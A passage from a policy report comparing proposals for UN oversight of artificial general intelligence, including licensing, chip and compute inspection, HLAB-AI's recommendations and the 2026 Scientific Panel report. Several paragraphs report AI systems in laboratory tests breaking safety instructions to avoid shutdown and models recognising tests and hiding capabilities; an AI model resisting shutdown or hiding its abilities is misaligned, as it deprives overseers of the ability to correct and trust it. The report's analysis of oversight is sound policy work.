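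Even the intended paragraph leaves out who would issue certificates and whether a developer would need one to get a licence. Certification could work without a legal requirement. One Delphi participant pointed to the international standards body ISO and predicted that investors, company boards and governments would insist on a similar mark for AGI. But such a mark, like exclusion from markets, would put little pressure on a laboratory that keeps an AGI for its own use.

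### From an enforcer to a feasibility study

The Millennium Project has scaled back the role it proposes for a UN agency. In August 2023 Glenn wanted an agency "to enforce rules, guardrails, auditing, and verification", according to the organization's press release. By the following April, it was leaving enforcement mainly to governments. Some Delphi participants had argued that the UN could not enforce AGI rules when it had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons or make countries keep their promises on greenhouse gases.

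In the 2024 open letter, the signatories hoped that a convention could "lead to the creation of a specialized agency" for all forms of AI, according to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*. In 2025 the AGI Panel asked only for a study of whether an agency was feasible, ideally through an expedited process.

A study is easier for governments to accept because it commits them to nothing. It could also settle the questions the licensing design leaves open. However, it postpones the agency that is supposed to certify national systems, and the three years Glenn set as a deadline have already started.

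### What inspectors could count

The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The panel mentioned it, but cautioned that governing AGI is far more complex than governing nuclear energy.

Nuclear inspectors measure physical material. They compare a country's uranium and plutonium with its records, and use seals, cameras and samples to detect material that has gone missing or that the country never declared. The amount matters too, because the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The agency cannot itself punish a country, but it can report violations to the UN Security Council.

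Lambert Hogenhout, a data and technology official at the UN Secretariat, told the Phase 1 researchers that an AI agency would be much harder to set up than the IAEA was. When states created the IAEA, atomic bombs already existed and everyone knew what they did, whereas nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five or ten years. Nuclear energy needs rare materials and specialised equipment, while AI developers share their methods openly and many people can get the hardware. AI also has no clear dividing line like the one between power stations and bombs.

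The point about hardware is weaker for the most advanced models, which developers train on large numbers of specialised chips in huge data centres. Inspectors could count those chips, track their sale, and look for large data centres by their electricity use. One Delphi participant preferred tracking shipments and energy use to trying to define the "most powerful" chips.

A count of chips shows only how much computing a company could do. Inspectors would need records from inside the data centre to find out how much it did. Jaan Tallinn, later a member of the AGI Panel, suggested in Phase 1 that regulators limit the number of calculations a developer may use for a model, because an auditor can measure that number. Such a limit would give inspectors a quantity to check, more like the plutonium that nuclear inspectors measure.

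Goertzel pointed out that a given level of intelligence will need fewer computers as AI advances, so regulators would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power and inspecting smaller sites. A trained model is also a set of files that someone can copy to another country, and inspectors could miss the copy even if they accounted for every chip.

Stuart Russell proposed a more direct control, chips that run only certifiably safe code. This would remove much of the need to catch violators afterwards, but it would require manufacturers to redesign their hardware, governments to deal with the chips already in use, and scientists to find a way to certify that an AGI is safe.

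Verifying that an AGI shares human values and does not deceive people, as the panel wanted, is the hardest part of the verification proposal. States could plausibly agree to let inspectors measure chips, electricity and calculations at large sites, but those measurements cannot establish an AGI's values or honesty. A Delphi participant doubted that anyone could say what would constitute proof of alignment when people cannot prove it even to one another.

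Glenn has a different objection to copying the IAEA. The list of models drawn from his earlier paper describes an IAEA-like body as among the easiest to understand but "likely to be too static to manage AGI". Inspectors who visit periodically could miss a system that rewrites itself between visits. The top-rated model is meant to solve this through continuous monitoring by narrow AI systems. One participant thought such systems could track well-defined indicators but doubted that they could tell whether an AGI had violated an ethical principle.

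## The UN's own advisory body and what the UN has done

The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI (HLAB-AI) was finishing its advice while the Millennium Project was preparing its open letter of September 2024. The advisory body also wanted the UN to play a larger role, but it did not recommend an international agency. Governments have since acted on some of its more modest proposals.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened HLAB-AI for twelve months from 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, drawn from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, a former Spanish official, co-chaired it, and its members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Members of both HLAB-AI and the later AGI Panel served in a personal capacity,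 but HLAB-AI reported to the serving Secretary-General and the AGI Panel to former Assembly presidents.

From the start, HLAB-AI's terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of an agency. The terms are printed in its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which came out about ten days after the open letter. TRT World's *10 things to know about UN's 'Governing AI for Humanity' report* (2024) noted that this was just before the Summit of the Future, where governments adopted the Global Digital Compact.

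HLAB-AI made seven recommendations: an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for AI training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. None would give the UN power over AI developers. For example, states would share information about serious AI incidents voluntarily, and the AI office would support the other initiatives without inspecting anyone.

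### When an agency might become necessary

The members gave two reasons for stopping there. After their consultations, they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers. They also found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

They returned to the question at the end of the report, under the heading "An international AI agency?". If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, they wrote, states might have to consider a stronger institution with those powers. They suggested that any of these developments could justify starting a formal process:

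- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of emerging "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the AI of 2024

A future agency could set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace or gravely violate human rights, and investigate incidents. It could verify that states meet their international obligations, coordinate emergency responses and remedies, and promote peaceful uses of AI. Such an agency would be close to the one Glenn called for in 2023, except that HLAB-AI did not mention licensing or certifying AI systems.

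The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. A "prospect" of uncontrollable AI is a forecast, and anyone who expected AGI within the decade could have argued in 2024 that the prospect already existed. HLAB-AI left the decision to member states but did not propose a test for them to apply. Glenn's slides from May 2026 include a more concrete list from the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who would shut down a system once it could improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. Evaluators could at least design tests for these abilities.

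HLAB-AI warned that because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, a response that starts only after a threat emerges may come too late. As a first step, it proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would look out for such threats. The scientific panel could commission research on these threats, and governments could use the policy dialogue to compare incidents.

They also looked at models that the Millennium Project has explored less. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, without a treaty. Its members review one another's compliance, and countries and companies that ignore its standards damage their reputations. In civil aviation, governments can close their markets to those who do not meet international safety standards. Either approach could start sooner than an agency that depends on a new convention, though neither would by itself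 give inspectors access to an AI company's unreleased models.

### How the two sets of proposals compare

| | HLAB-AI | AGI Panel and Millennium Project |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All AI, mainly its near-term risks and benefits | Future AGI |
| Binding force | No new treaty for now | A framework convention and national licensing laws |
| Agency | Not now, perhaps later | The panel wanted a feasibility study, and the project wants an agency |
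| Verification | A possible task for a later agency | International certification, with UN checks on national licensing |
| Urgency | Steps the UN could take within a year, then watch for new risks | Start on treaty and agency now, because AGI could arrive this decade |

The AGI Panel and HLAB-AI disagree mainly over how much evidence is needed before creating an institution. The AGI Panel argues that states need years to build one, so they must start before the danger is visible. HLAB-AI's caution is also reasonable, because an agency founded in 2024 to inspect AGI would have had no agreed definition of AGI and, by the panel's own account, no AGI to inspect. A feasibility study lies between the two positions, and HLAB-AI's reasoning does not rule it out.

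HLAB-AI also relied on a survey of 348 experts from 68 countries, which the UN's technology office conducted for it in May 2024. Of those experts, 71% were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. The Millennium Project instead asked its participants what rules AGI would need. An 18-month horizon helps set priorities, but it gives little weight to AGI, which most people expected later.

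HLAB-AI's proposals offered poorer countries more than the AGI Panel's did. HLAB-AI counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It wanted the fund and the training centres to help such countries use AI. The AGI Panel promised a fair distribution of AGI's benefits but proposed no comparable fund or training. This difference could affect support for a special session, which needs the backing of most UN members.

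### The links between the two groups

Under its terms of reference, the AGI Panel was to build on HLAB-AI's recommendations and on work by UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and others. The terms, reproduced in the UNCPGA report, were a response to the Council's Seoul Declaration of 2024. They contain no instruction to avoid duplicating HLAB-AI's work, although HLAB-AI's own terms required it not to duplicate existing forums.

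Jaan Tallinn sat on both bodies. HLAB-AI's report represented a majority consensus and did not commit any member to every point, so his membership does not show that he opposed an agency in 2024 or changed his mind afterwards. HLAB-AI received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The report's annexes do not list the senders, and there is no documented submission from the Millennium Project.

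### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, governments took up the first two recommendations. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and set the terms for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Onmanorama (2026) describes the negotiations between governments and the wider consultations that preceded the resolution.

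The panel's 40 members took up their posts in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who had served on the AGI Panel, chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects, and it can give the Assembly up to two updates a year. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's President, chaired one of these updates, according to a United Nations transcript. Governments can therefore discuss the science of advanced AI in the Assembly without calling a special session.

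The resolution restricts the panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters. This excludes some of the dangers the AGI Panel considered most serious, such as swarms of autonomous weapons and an arms race between states.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with thousands of participants and four thematic clusters, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded, announced that the panel's next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. HLAB-AI had wanted two meetings a year. The Dialogue lets governments and others exchange views, but it is not a treaty negotiation. In July 2026 the global fund was still a proposal.

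### What the panel wrote about losing control

The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, after about a month and a half of writing. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses the term "artificial general intelligence" only once, in a passage on how the meaning of AI has changed. It neither assesses when AGI might arrive nor recommends rules for it.

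The members were much more direct about loss of control. They wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. Developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members also warned that a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

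The panel also described much of what Glenn calls mid AGI, without using the term. Developers were reportedly using AI to write 75% of their new code. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel described these results as a minimum because AI had improved since the tests. Some forecasters expect this use of AI to speed up AI development, and the panel warned that faster progress would make loss of control more likely. It listed self-improving agents as a long-term development without giving a date, whereas Glenn expects them in two to five years.

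These findings support the Millennium Project's claim that the danger deserves international attention, but they do not settle whether states need a convention or an agency. The panel's mandate is to assess evidence rather than prescribe policy. At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it less able to provide scientific evidence, according to a United Nations transcript.

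### Why the panel has no AGI working group

Two months earlier, Bengio had expected the report to go less far. In remarks included in Glenn's slides for the former Assembly presidents, he predicted that it would mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that could follow. He said there was "unfortunately no AGI working group" on the UN panel. One group dealt with misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and related safety issues, but most members worried more about current harms, inequality, human rights, the concentration of power, the global South and the environment. Bengio said these members resisted more hypothetical subjects.

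That prediction was wrong. The published report describes deception as relevant to "loss-of-control scenarios". Either the members changed their minds during drafting or the resistance was weaker than Bengio thought.

Bengio said the resistance came from academics as well as members with ties to industry, so commercial interest cannot fully explain it. The members had good reasons to prioritise present harms, which have identifiable victims. The panel cited an estimate that people had used AI to turn images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualised deepfakes, and it described court cases over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Scientists can study such cases directly, while estimates of when AGI will arrive depend on disputed definitions and forecasts. Bengio agreed that the other members' concerns "also matter".

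The panel's way of working also favours claims with broad support. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. This makes the panel's warning about loss of control more persuasive, because the warning survived review by members who doubted more speculative risks. It also means that the panel may be slow to warn of a danger with little direct evidence. The members acknowledged this difficulty and called it an "evidence dilemma", because governments need evidence to act but may be too late by the time they have it.

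Glenn wanted the panel to set up a working group on AGI. The panel's list of possible future briefs includes the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and AI in space, law and finance, but not AGI or loss of control. But the list is open-ended, and the panel offered to take on new tasks from member states. A government that wanted the UN to study AGI could ask the panel to do it, which would be much easier than winning a majority for a special session.

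### What the United States and China want

In 2024 the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. The American resolution dealt with safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one with helping countries build AI capacity.

The American position changed under President Trump. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the scientific panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour.

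Trump has since become more willing to discuss the risks, but not to accept strong rules. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The Millennium Project's licensing plan would count as robust regulation by almost any standard.

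China gives the UN a larger role. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese government hoped to base in Shanghai. An action plan released at the same time supported the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue. China's proposals emphasise development, shared technology and common standards, and do not include inspectors who could demand access to Chinese laboratories. China's support for the UN as a forum therefore does not mean it would support the agency Glenn proposes, and a new organisation in Shanghai could compete with that agency for members and money.

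The United States can veto resolutions in the Security Council, but it cannot veto a resolution or a special session in the General Assembly. The 117 votes for the scientific panel were also well above the 97 needed to call a session. But voting for an advisory panel commits a government to little. Supporting a session on AGI would be a bigger commitment, particularly if its purpose was to begin work on a treaty.

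### The special session and Guterres's deadline

No member state appears to have formally requested a special session on AGI by early December 2026. Glenn's slides from May name no government as a sponsor and mention no reply from an Assembly President to the open letters. Philémon Yang and his successors may have replied privately, but there appears to be no public response to the request for a session.

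Guterres has gone further than the governments. At the July launch of the scientific panel's report, he told them "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

Guterres's call is more ambitious than HLAB-AI's advice and closer to the Millennium Project's timetable, but it concerns AI in general rather than AGI and does not oblige any government to negotiate. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so persuading governments will be his successor's job for nearly all of the year he proposed.
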